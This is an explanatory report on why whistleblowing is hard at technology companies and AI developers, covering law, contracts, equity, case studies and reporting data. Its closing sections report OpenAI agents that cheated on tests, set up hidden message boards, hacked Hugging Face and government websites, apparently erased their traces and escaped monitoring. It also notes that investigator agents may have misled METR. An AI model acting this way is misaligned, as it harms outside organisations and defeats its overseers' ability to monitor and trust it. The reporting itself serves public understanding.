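# Whistleblowing in technology companies and at AI developers: the obstacles and how they differ

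## What is whistleblowing, and why is it harder in a technology company?

Whistleblowing is using inside knowledge to report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A whistleblower can be an accountant, a nurse or a programmer, and may have already left the job. Regulators depend on whistleblowers because a complex organisation can do wrong without outsiders noticing. The United States and the European Union both forbid employers to punish at least some of them. Staff at software companies and at AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models, often see a problem long before anyone outside could. They also find it unusually hard to report one, because of the product, their contracts, their pay and the state of the law.

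Most researchers start from a definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* in 1985. Under this definition, whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses an illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about it. "Illegitimate" covers acts that members or society do not accept as within the organisation's authority, even if they are legal. The law mostly protects a narrower range of disclosures, and a good part of the trouble at AI developers comes from the gap between this definition and what the law protects.

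Leaking overlaps with whistleblowing. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, so an engineer who sends a reporter pictures of next year's phone has leaked without reporting any wrongdoing. In technology the two often coincide because companies release so little information themselves. The legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* that leaks have become the de facto source of crucial information for lawmakers and the public.

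Internal dissent is disagreement with a choice the company is entitled to make, and Near and Miceli exclude mere suggestions for improvement from their definition of whistleblowing. Dissent is hard to separate from whistleblowing at an AI developer, where a dispute over a launch date may also be a dispute over how much danger the public should bear. Resigning in protest is "exit", in the terms Near and Miceli borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman, while whistleblowing is "voice". An employee can do both by resigning and then reporting the problem, but someone who resigns silently tells nobody what it was.

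Scholars disagree about whether a report that stays inside the company counts as whistleblowing. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses a separate term for it. In practice, people often report internally before they report externally. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers it studied made their first report outside the company, and over 80% made their last report outside. Beri and Baker drew the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, which probably inflates the second figure, because people rarely become well known when the company settles their complaint quietly.

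### Four questions that decide whether the law protects a report

An American employer may by default dismiss someone for almost any reason, a complaint included. Bloch-Wehba (2023), in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*, describes the exceptions as a patchwork that varies by subject and industry, whereas a European Union directive sets minimum standards for people who report legal violations in many fields. Retaliation is any penalty an employer imposes because a person reported, from dismissal to lost pay or a blocked career. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Four questions decide whether a report is one, and what that is worth:

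1. **Who reports?** Most laws cover employees. Contractors may fall outside.
2. **What do they report?** Usually it has to be a violation of law. Some statutes also cover a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that protects reports of serious, concrete risks even where no law was broken.
3. **To whom?** A law may protect a report to a government agency or a manager and leave out the same report to a newspaper.
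4. **What remedy follows retaliation?** Typically the worker can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the old job back.

The first three questions follow the design choices for AI whistleblower law in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The usual remedies come from LawAI's guide for lawmakers, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. An unfavorable answer to any of the first three questions leaves the report unprotected, while a poor answer to the fourth leaves the worker with a right of little use.

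### A mechanic, a software engineer and an AI developer's employee

Suppose a mechanic at an American airline finds that a colleague has fitted a part of doubtful origin. The mechanic can point to the part and check the work against a written standard. eCFR's *Performance rules (general)* requires maintenance to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The industry also has an expert regulator in the FAA.

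The *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, enacted in 2000, protects employees of airlines and of their contractors and suppliers who report an alleged violation of an FAA rule or another federal aviation-safety law. They can report to their employer or to the federal government. If the employer retaliates, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay and to pay compensation.

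Under the FAA's guidance document *Whistleblower Protection Program (Air Carrier)* (2004), the mechanic needs only a good-faith belief that the employer broke a rule. The mechanic doesn't need to have evidence or know which rule was broken, because investigating that is the FAA's job. But this doesn't prevent a dismissal, and the FAA warns that protection comes only after the fact. The mechanic then has 90 days to complain, and loses if the employer can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

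A software engineer usually has the evidence too. An engineer who finds code that sends customers' location data to an advertiser, after the company promised it would not, can point to the code. But the engineer may lack legal protection or a regulator equipped to act. Bloch-Wehba points out that a statute may protect someone who reports financial fraud but not someone who reports a data breach. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American regulator of new technology, lacks the authority and resources to check systematically whether companies obey its orders. Some technology workers have got around these problems by going to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, on the ground that their company misled investors. This gives them a rule to cite and an agency to report to, though that agency specializes in company disclosures, not software.

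An employee of an AI developer who wants to report a concern may have no visible defect to point to, no broken rule to cite and no expert regulator to tell, partly because of how companies build AI models. Programmers build a network of simple connected units, feed it an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The model's behaviour comes from this training rather than from instructions written line by line. More training then makes the network into a product that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The connection strengths are numbers called weights, and because they hold what the model has learned, anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, developing a leading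 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason developers guard the weights closely.

Developers can't simply read a model's behaviour off its code, because nobody wrote that behaviour, so they find out what the model can do by testing it. They set it tasks in areas such as hacking or virology and use prompts to try to get past its safeguards. Sometimes they let an independent organisation such as METR do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

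The company then decides whether to release the model, often under a safety policy it wrote itself. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, and still be able to change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall them.

So the "defect" that worries the employee is typically a test score, or a test that nobody ran, and the harm it points to may never happen. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not break any existing law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue for stronger protection in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They make a similar point about the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who asked for a right to warn in 2024, saying that the risks those staff feared were not yet illegal.

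A law that covers substantial and specific dangers may be of limited use to whistleblowers at AI developers. Experts disagree widely about the risks from powerful AI, and nobody can say with confidence when those risks might arise, so such a danger may be hard to prove, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. In early December 2026, a dedicated federal regulator for the most advanced AI existed only in three proposed bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

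Some concerns at AI developers are ordinary. An employee who finds that the company has lied to investors is in at least as good a position as the software engineer. The hard cases involve concerns specific to AI.

### From noticing a problem to reporting it

Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a series of decisions. The observer decides whether what she has seen is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop, and whether to punish her. For example, three weeks before a new model launches, a tester at an AI developer might find that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon if the request is slightly reworded.

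She sees only part of what is happening. Another team builds the filters that might catch such requests, and somebody else holds the launch plan. Technology companies often restrict what staff can open, sometimes even colleagues' calendars. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample contains only people who reported, so it cannot show how many others saw a fragment and kept quiet, but it does suggest that people want to know a good deal before they act.

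Next she has to judge whether the model's help is any better than a textbook's and whether it would work in a real laboratory. Equally qualified colleagues may disagree with her. Near and Miceli expect people to call something wrong less readily when the evidence is ambiguous, as hers is.

She may not find a legal ground for protection. California, home to most of the leading AI developers, protects employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI describes a case much like hers, in which the statute does not apply unless the launch itself violates some law or regulation. California has since passed an AI safety law with its own whistleblower provisions, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

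The contracts she signed are another obstacle. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing information the company treats as confidential, which normally includes unpublished test results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but she cannot count on that, and LawAI considers the uncertainty alone a powerful deterrent. Some statutes include an anti-waiver clause, which makes contracts that waive whistleblower rights unenforceable.

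Her findings may also be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. She could be sued or even prosecuted for disclosing them to the wrong person. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could get a rival's weights by hiring one employee with access to them. And if she published exactly how she got the model to help, someone might use her method to build the weapon.

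Pay also makes whistleblowing harder in a technology company. Staff receive part of their pay in shares or similar units, which they earn gradually, often over four years, in a process called vesting. An employee who is granted 4,000 units in equal yearly parts and leaves after two years keeps 2,000 (her vested equity) and loses the other 2,000 (unvested). Dismissal therefore costs her more than a salary, and the loss grows with the company's value. If the company is private, she cannot sell even her vested units on a stock exchange and may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares. Vested equity is normally safe, but OpenAI for a time required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep theirs. Given such losses, Boot (2022) asks in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* whether whistleblowing can be a duty at all or goes beyond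 duty.

She might try to stay anonymous, but technology companies track keystrokes, mouse movements and even workers' personal devices, according to Bloch-Wehba. If only a handful of people saw the test result, the company can probably guess who passed it on without surveillance. Staying anonymous can also mean giving up legal protection. The aircraft mechanic may call the FAA's safety hotline without giving a name, but has to give one to claim protection from retaliation.

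She still has to decide whom to tell. Her manager may have set the launch date. If she uses an internal channel, such as the company's own hotline, compliance office or board committee, the secret stays safe but the company decides what to do. A government office may have nobody who can interpret the test. A journalist can get the public's attention, but many of the laws that would protect her if she reported elsewhere don't cover reports to the press.

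The tester's decision may depend more on what she expects the listener to do than on her fear of punishment. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of United States federal employees, in which about 80% of respondents put the chance that a report would have an effect among their two most important motives, and about 40% put protection from retaliation among them. Civil servants have no company shares to lose, so fear may matter more at an AI developer. Still, if the tester thinks nobody she could tell would be able to judge whether she is right, she has a reason to keep quiet even where the law protects her.

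## What happened to technology workers who reported problems?

Five well-known technology workers who reported problems between 2018 and 2024 fared very differently. Shane Jones complained about a Microsoft product and still works at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski complained about Tesla, beat the company in court several times, and is unemployed and in debt. Frances Haugen left Facebook before she went public, Jack Poulson resigned from Google in protest, and Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a research paper. All five appear in a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which puts insiders at AI companies in touch with lawyers. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on its accounts but did not contact the companies, so the accounts probably favour the whistleblowers.

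### Haugen and Krupski: two large leaks

Haugen was a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), on a team working on civic integrity. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, she resigned and then gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and *The Wall Street Journal*. She alleged, among other things, that a 2018 change to Facebook's algorithm had favoured polarising content, and that the company knew its products did harm and hid it.

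Frances Haugen had seen how hard her colleagues at Facebook found it to fix things from inside. In a conversation published by Tech Policy Press, she told Jeff Horwitz, the *Journal* reporter she had contacted, that they were torn because they knew about problems that might get people killed, but also knew that if they quit, one fewer person would be working on them. She told an audience at Duke University that many people had been raising the alarm for ten years and that her documents validated their warnings. She secretly copied 22,000 pages, according to Duke Today's *Facebook Whistleblower to Students* (2023).

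Facebook replied with a 1,300-word statement that her testimony did not reflect the company, Fortune (2021) reported. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, also denied in a post that the company put profit over safety. In August 2026, Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta for eight years, testified that Zuckerberg's denials in that post were untrue, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He testified in a federal court in Oakland, where a group of states had taken Meta to trial. Meta denies the states' allegations.

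Two juries had already found against Meta that March, one in New Mexico and one in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. It is hard to say how much Haugen's leak contributed to these verdicts. Hughes (2026), in *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*, describes the leak as the watershed that led to the New Mexico trial, but the jurors there had to ask whether they would see her documents at all.

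Haugen may well have affected the final text of the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, but AIWI goes too far in crediting her with influencing their introduction. The European Commission proposed the first in December 2020 and the British government published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before the *Journal* ran its first story.

Haugen had already resigned from Facebook, so the company could not dismiss her. She has since made a career of the subject. According to Tech Europe's *Meta will complain for as long as it can*, she lives in Puerto Rico and works for a think tank, among other employers.

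Lukasz Krupski prepared cars for delivery at a Tesla site in Norway. In March 2019 he burned himself pulling a component out of a car that had caught fire, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, emailed to thank him and invite further feedback. Krupski then told Musk about flammable items in the service area and a lack of fire extinguishers. Within weeks, according to AIWI's account, *Lukasz Krupski*, he noticed monitoring software on his work laptop, and his manager told him that his emails had caused problems with Musk. Tesla moved him to a less visible position and formally sanctioned him. The company had no formal whistleblowing channel.

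In late 2021 he discovered that a service engineer could open almost anything on Tesla's internal systems, including years of complaints from customers whose cars had accelerated or braked unpredictably. In some cases, Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, was on. This time he went straight to the SEC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator.

AIWI says that Tesla dismissed him the following month. *Whistleblower reveals 100 Gigabytes of Tesla Files*, an article by WeMoral, which sells reporting tools, dates the dismissal to 2022 and says Tesla's reasons were time management and unauthorised photography. The date matters because a dismissal within weeks of a report looks more like punishment than one much later, but only if Tesla knew about the report.

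Krupski then gave the files to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which began publishing them in May 2023. Tesla called him a "disgruntled former employee" and got an injunction that stopped him from sharing the data with anyone, including regulators. Police searched his home and took nearly all his electronic devices.

In July 2024 a Norwegian district court sided with Krupski and lifted the injunction. It found that he had tried to report inside Tesla but no one had listened, and that he had a right to inform the authorities and the media, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024). The ruling protected his disclosure to a newspaper, which many American whistleblower laws would not have done.

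That December he won again, this time over the retaliation. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* reports that the court awarded him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000) in damages and nearly 2 million kroner for legal costs. He had asked for €250,000, according to Carscoops. Krupski writes on his fundraising page, *Support Truth and Justice*, that Norway's Supreme Court dismissed Tesla's last appeal in March 2026 and that an appeal court was to hear his main claim for compensation in April. He also describes himself as unemployed, deeply in debt and in poor health.

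According to AIWI, his reports contributed to Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. He told *The New York Times* that the regulator interviewed him several times. But the regulator also had its own long-running investigation of Autopilot, according to the *Times* article (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Man vs. Musk*, 2023), so the recall might have happened without him.

### Poulson, Gebru and Jones

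Jack Poulson worked at Google in 2018, when the company was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. AIWI says that he spent about a month asking for an explanation inside the company, then resigned and campaigned against the project. Google ended the project, but other employees had also protested, so it is unclear how much Poulson's resignation contributed. He objected to the product's purpose, which fits Near and Miceli's category of "illegitimate" practices better than any legal prohibition.

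Timnit Gebru studied AI ethics at Google. In 2020, executives blocked her from publishing research on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, although her manager had approved it. AIWI says Google then pushed her out, while Google said she had resigned. About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting her, members of Congress made a formal inquiry, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. She later founded her own research institute.

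Gebru's case is the most similar of the five to those that now arise at AI developers. She was warning about a technology that few people outside the field had used, and Google could treat the matter as an ordinary decision about what its researchers may publish. Her warning was arguably internal dissent rather than whistleblowing, at least until Google suppressed the work.

Shane Jones found that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's AI image generator, would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He first raised the problem inside Microsoft, then took it to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate in 2024. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features, and Jones kept his job. His evidence was unusually easy to check, since anyone could type in a prompt and see the result. That may have helped him, although it is impossible to tell from one case.

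### How often do whistleblowers suffer for it?

Beri and Baker studied a wider set of 30 cases, drawn at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. For each one, they typically spent one and a half to three hours on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives.

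Beri and Baker left a field blank when the evidence for it was thin, so many of their results are ranges. For example, they give the rate of retaliation as 57% to 67% because they confirmed it in 17 of the 30 cases and could not tell in another three. The most common forms were harassment (27% to 37%) and unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers, improved those of 17% to 30%, and made little difference to the others.

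At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a moral motive. Because whistleblowers have an interest in sounding noble, Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case and looked at what each person stood to gain. They could not rule out a moral motive in any case, which suggests that their method has trouble detecting when one is absent. They also cite a study, again based on self-reports, in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons even though they stood to collect 15% to 25% of any money recovered.

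Whistleblowers often had other motives alongside moral ones. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. A company that calls a whistleblower disgruntled, as Tesla did with Krupski, may therefore be right about the person's feelings, but those feelings have no bearing on whether the reported problem, such as faulty brakes, is real.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two later lost their anonymity, including Chelsea Manning, who had leaked to WikiLeaks. Beri and Baker don't believe that the 13% holds for whistleblowers in general, because anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. They also suspect that many of the people they studied were too distressed to plan carefully.

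Fame affects the other numbers too, but it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the figure for retaliation. A dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story, which would raise the figure. But the sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded, and those whose reports failed may have suffered more. Even if the lists were perfectly representative, a sample of only 30 cases would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

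The data are even less informative about technology companies in particular. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases, and the most common fields are intelligence and energy. None of the cases is recent enough to involve the current generation of AI. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to have more to lose personally, because their careers pay so well and because the industry is so tightly knit that they could lose much of their social circle. Their sample offers some support for the second reason. Social pressure weighed against reporting in at least 47% of cases, about as often as fear of retaliation (at least 43%) or doubt that anyone would act (at least 40%).

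### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases add

AIWI's collection, published in March 2026, focuses much more closely on AI. AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It narrowed these to cases about AI safety or frontier AI companies, and has so far published 22. Six of these involve named whistleblowers: Haugen, Krupski, Poulson, Gebru, Jones and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The other 16 cases are anonymous and became public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

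According to AIWI, all six named cases had an impact on the company. But AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and it worked from public information, so a report that nobody noticed could hardly have been included. Three of the six workers founded organisations that work on AI accountability, but a worker who quietly left the industry after a failed complaint would also be much harder to find.

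AIWI's collection cannot be used to judge how common whistleblowing is at AI developers, or whether it is growing. AIWI also concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces reporting under one's own name, with 16 cases in a year against six in nearly a decade, but the two counts are not comparable. Each named case is the story of a person or a small group, while an anonymous case can be any suitable news story with unnamed sources. Some of the sources were not insiders at the company. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* includes a former Pentagon official who criticised a contract with xAI, and leaders of nonprofits who spoke openly about subpoenas they had received from OpenAI. The totals are also inconsistent, with seven cases about OpenAI and six about xAI in the detailed list, but six and five in AIWI's summary.

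It is more useful as a record of what people at AI developers tell journalists, much of which concerns things that had already happened. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking the company's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material, and said it sometimes complied. A Meta employee revealed an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it. Other stories were about business, such as the slow progress of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project.

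Few of the cases are about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. In the clearest one, from April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. METR, an independent testing organisation, corroborated their account. AIWI's list of results includes a changed debate about OpenAI's safety framework and scrutiny from Congress, but no change to the testing.

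Meta's policy and OpenAI's testing are only two cases, but one plausible reason they ended differently is that anyone who read Meta's policy could see what was wrong with it, and Meta could fix it by rewriting the document. OpenAI's testing schedule was harder to judge because even specialists disagree about how much testing is enough.

### Do people report inside the company first?

AIWI says that people usually report internally first, whereas half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported outside their company. If most people do start inside, a company's own hotline can catch most problems early, and a law that protects only reports to the government will come too late for many of them.

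AIWI says in its announcement that the whistleblowers in the six named cases used internal channels first, but its own case list marks Haugen and Kokotajlo as having reported only externally. That leaves four out of six who started internally, which is consistent with Beri and Baker's 15 out of 30. If half of all whistleblowers started internally, a random group of six would include four or more of them about a third of the time.

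Beri and Baker's finding that half reported internally first also covers people who could not have done so because they were outsiders. Erin Brockovich did not work for the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which she exposed, and Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, did not work for Madoff. If both were counted as having started outside, excluding them raises the share who started inside to 15 of 28, or 54%.

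The SEC's award data show the same pattern as AIWI's cases, but more strongly. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and most of the employees it has paid had first raised the problem with their employer. But award recipients are a small and unusual group. Beri and Baker note that in the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints, and only 47 people received an award. Employees who have already argued the matter with their managers may have better evidence by the time they reach the SEC, and therefore a better chance of receiving an award.

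A bigger problem is that all of these figures leave out nearly every complaint that a company settled quietly. The share of all reports that start inside the company is therefore probably higher than any of these sources suggests, perhaps well above half. Companies could count the reports they receive, but those counts would leave out people who went straight to a regulator or a journalist.

What counts as a first report is also less clear than the percentages suggest. AIWI counts Krupski as having reported internally first because he emailed Musk in 2019, but those emails were about fire safety. When he found the complaints about unexpected acceleration two years later, he went directly to regulators, having learned what happened to people who wrote to Musk. AIWI counts Haugen as having reported only externally, but by her own account people had been raising the alarm for years before she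 did. It also counts the anonymous cases as external, but in one of them former employees of X and xAI said that the safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could be used to make child abuse images.

In several of these cases, people reported outside the company after raising the problem internally had failed, either for them or for colleagues they had watched. This fits the finding of a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, cited by Beri and Baker, that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients with each attempt. The pattern also suggests that employees will stop using a hotline if they see that earlier reports led to nothing.

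Money can also affect whether employees report internally or externally first. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's new award programme gives whistleblowers credit only for misconduct the department does not already know about. Companies, too, get credit for reporting themselves only if they do so first. An employee who has found a fraud therefore has a reason not to report it internally, because her employer might use her warning to report it to the department before she does. A tester at an AI developer who is worried about a model that breaks no law has no such reason, and is more likely to start with her manager.

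## Why can outsiders see so little of what happens inside an AI developer?

Outsiders would need fewer whistleblowers if they could check an AI developer's work themselves, but three things stop them. The company keeps some information secret, some of its models and test results exist only on its own computers, and not even the company can fully explain why its models behave as they do. A whistleblower can reveal secrets, but can only partly make up for outsiders' lack of access to the models, and may not be able to explain the models' behavior either.

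### Secrets, internal models and unexplained behaviour

Secrecy is the most familiar problem. Bloch-Wehba writes that some technology companies use NDAs, claim trade secrecy and require employees to clear social media posts with the public relations department, and that the transparency reports companies choose to publish are often incomplete. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires its training data. OpenAI had said only that the data for two of its models included public information, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers, and an employee with the right document could supply the missing detail.

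A document is less help to outsiders when it concerns a model they can't use. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had never intended to release the model, so no customer or academic had tried it. Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and METR, the testing organisation, had to investigate the behaviour of a model it could not run. Shane Jones's complaint about Microsoft's image generator was far easier to check because the product was public.

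Even investigators with access to the records can't explain some of what the model did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that a large share of the model's running copies stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and that METR doesn't know why. METR is also unsure why copies that worked hard to disguise their actions made no effort to disguise their reasoning. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes a related case, in which a security firm found that OpenAI's systems had tried to erase their traces after hacking Australian government websites but could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

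Investigators rely heavily on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this may be getting less useful. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI's own tests of a newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour.

### The case for relying on insiders

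Bloch-Wehba argues that lawmakers and regulators often struggle to understand even the basics of a new technology, and that the companies that could inform them control what gets out. Leaks from insiders supply some of the missing information and challenge the companies' broad claims that it had to be secret. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who broke a nondisclosure agreement to tell *The Guardian* how his former employer, Cambridge Analytica, had used Facebook data to target voters by psychological type. His disclosures set off a series of federal inquiries, but no statute would have protected him if the company had tried to enforce the agreement.

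*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) reaches a similar view from discrimination law. Many of the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or a job are company property, which shields them from scrutiny. Courts have often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. People who are harmed may not know it. The American Civil Liberties Union complained in 2018 that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men, and its lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Someone inside the company can know, so Katyal wants stronger whistleblower protection, alongside codes of conduct and impact statements.

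Both scholars admit this is second best. Katyal says rules requiring transparency would be desirable, and she looks to private industry largely because legislators were reluctant to act. She also thinks many biased algorithms come from innocent mistakes that their makers miss. This limits what whistleblowing can do, because insiders can't report a problem that none of them has noticed.

Bloch-Wehba concludes that whistleblowing is an incomplete source of information unless systematic transparency rules accompany it. People speak up more where a statute protects them, so the patchwork of American law shapes what the public hears about. Workers with more to lose are less likely to speak up, and she cites research suggesting that women are more likely to report wrongdoing and more likely to suffer retaliation. Whistleblowing also encourages what political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight,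 in which Congress waits for somebody to raise an alarm, rather than "police patrol" oversight, in which it inspects regularly. A Congress that moves from one scandal to the next may never pass broader legislation, such as a comprehensive privacy law.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of hacking skill. OpenAI gave the test to thousands of agents, which are copies of AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had improvised inside OpenAI's software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

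According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the intrusion, on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly admitted its part the next day.

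OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and talked in some depth to nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and could ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation was sound.

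OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions, apart from losses noted in the report. It also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected its judgement in drafting and editing.

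The German wiki incident happened earlier but became public later. In May and June, agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were swapping tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

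OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it on 4 September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) later said the company's reported silence had lasted months. METR did not investigate the wiki because METR's terms excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training.

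The public learned of the incidents involving government websites in stages. On 24 September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico that outside researchers had found and OpenAI had not disclosed. The next day OpenAI announced that its agents had used two SEC websites and US census data in unexpected ways, but that it had found no access to anything non-public. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in a continuing review of its models' behaviour. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the agents had acted without the company's knowledge.

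On the same day Transluce, an independent AI research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) pieced together the evidence from a public web archive and a database of web addresses. They found agents probing sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, though Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations. METR's report does not cover these cases, because its terms had not allowed it to investigate whether the agents used their message board to hack anyone besides Hugging Face.

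### What a leaker could hand over

Frances Haugen copied documents that Facebook employees had written for each other, and a reporter or a senator could understand them. AI developers have similar documents, such as launch plans and emails. But the best evidence about what a model did is often a log, and METR has found that logs are hard to read.

The agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents once missed a large amount of data and once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

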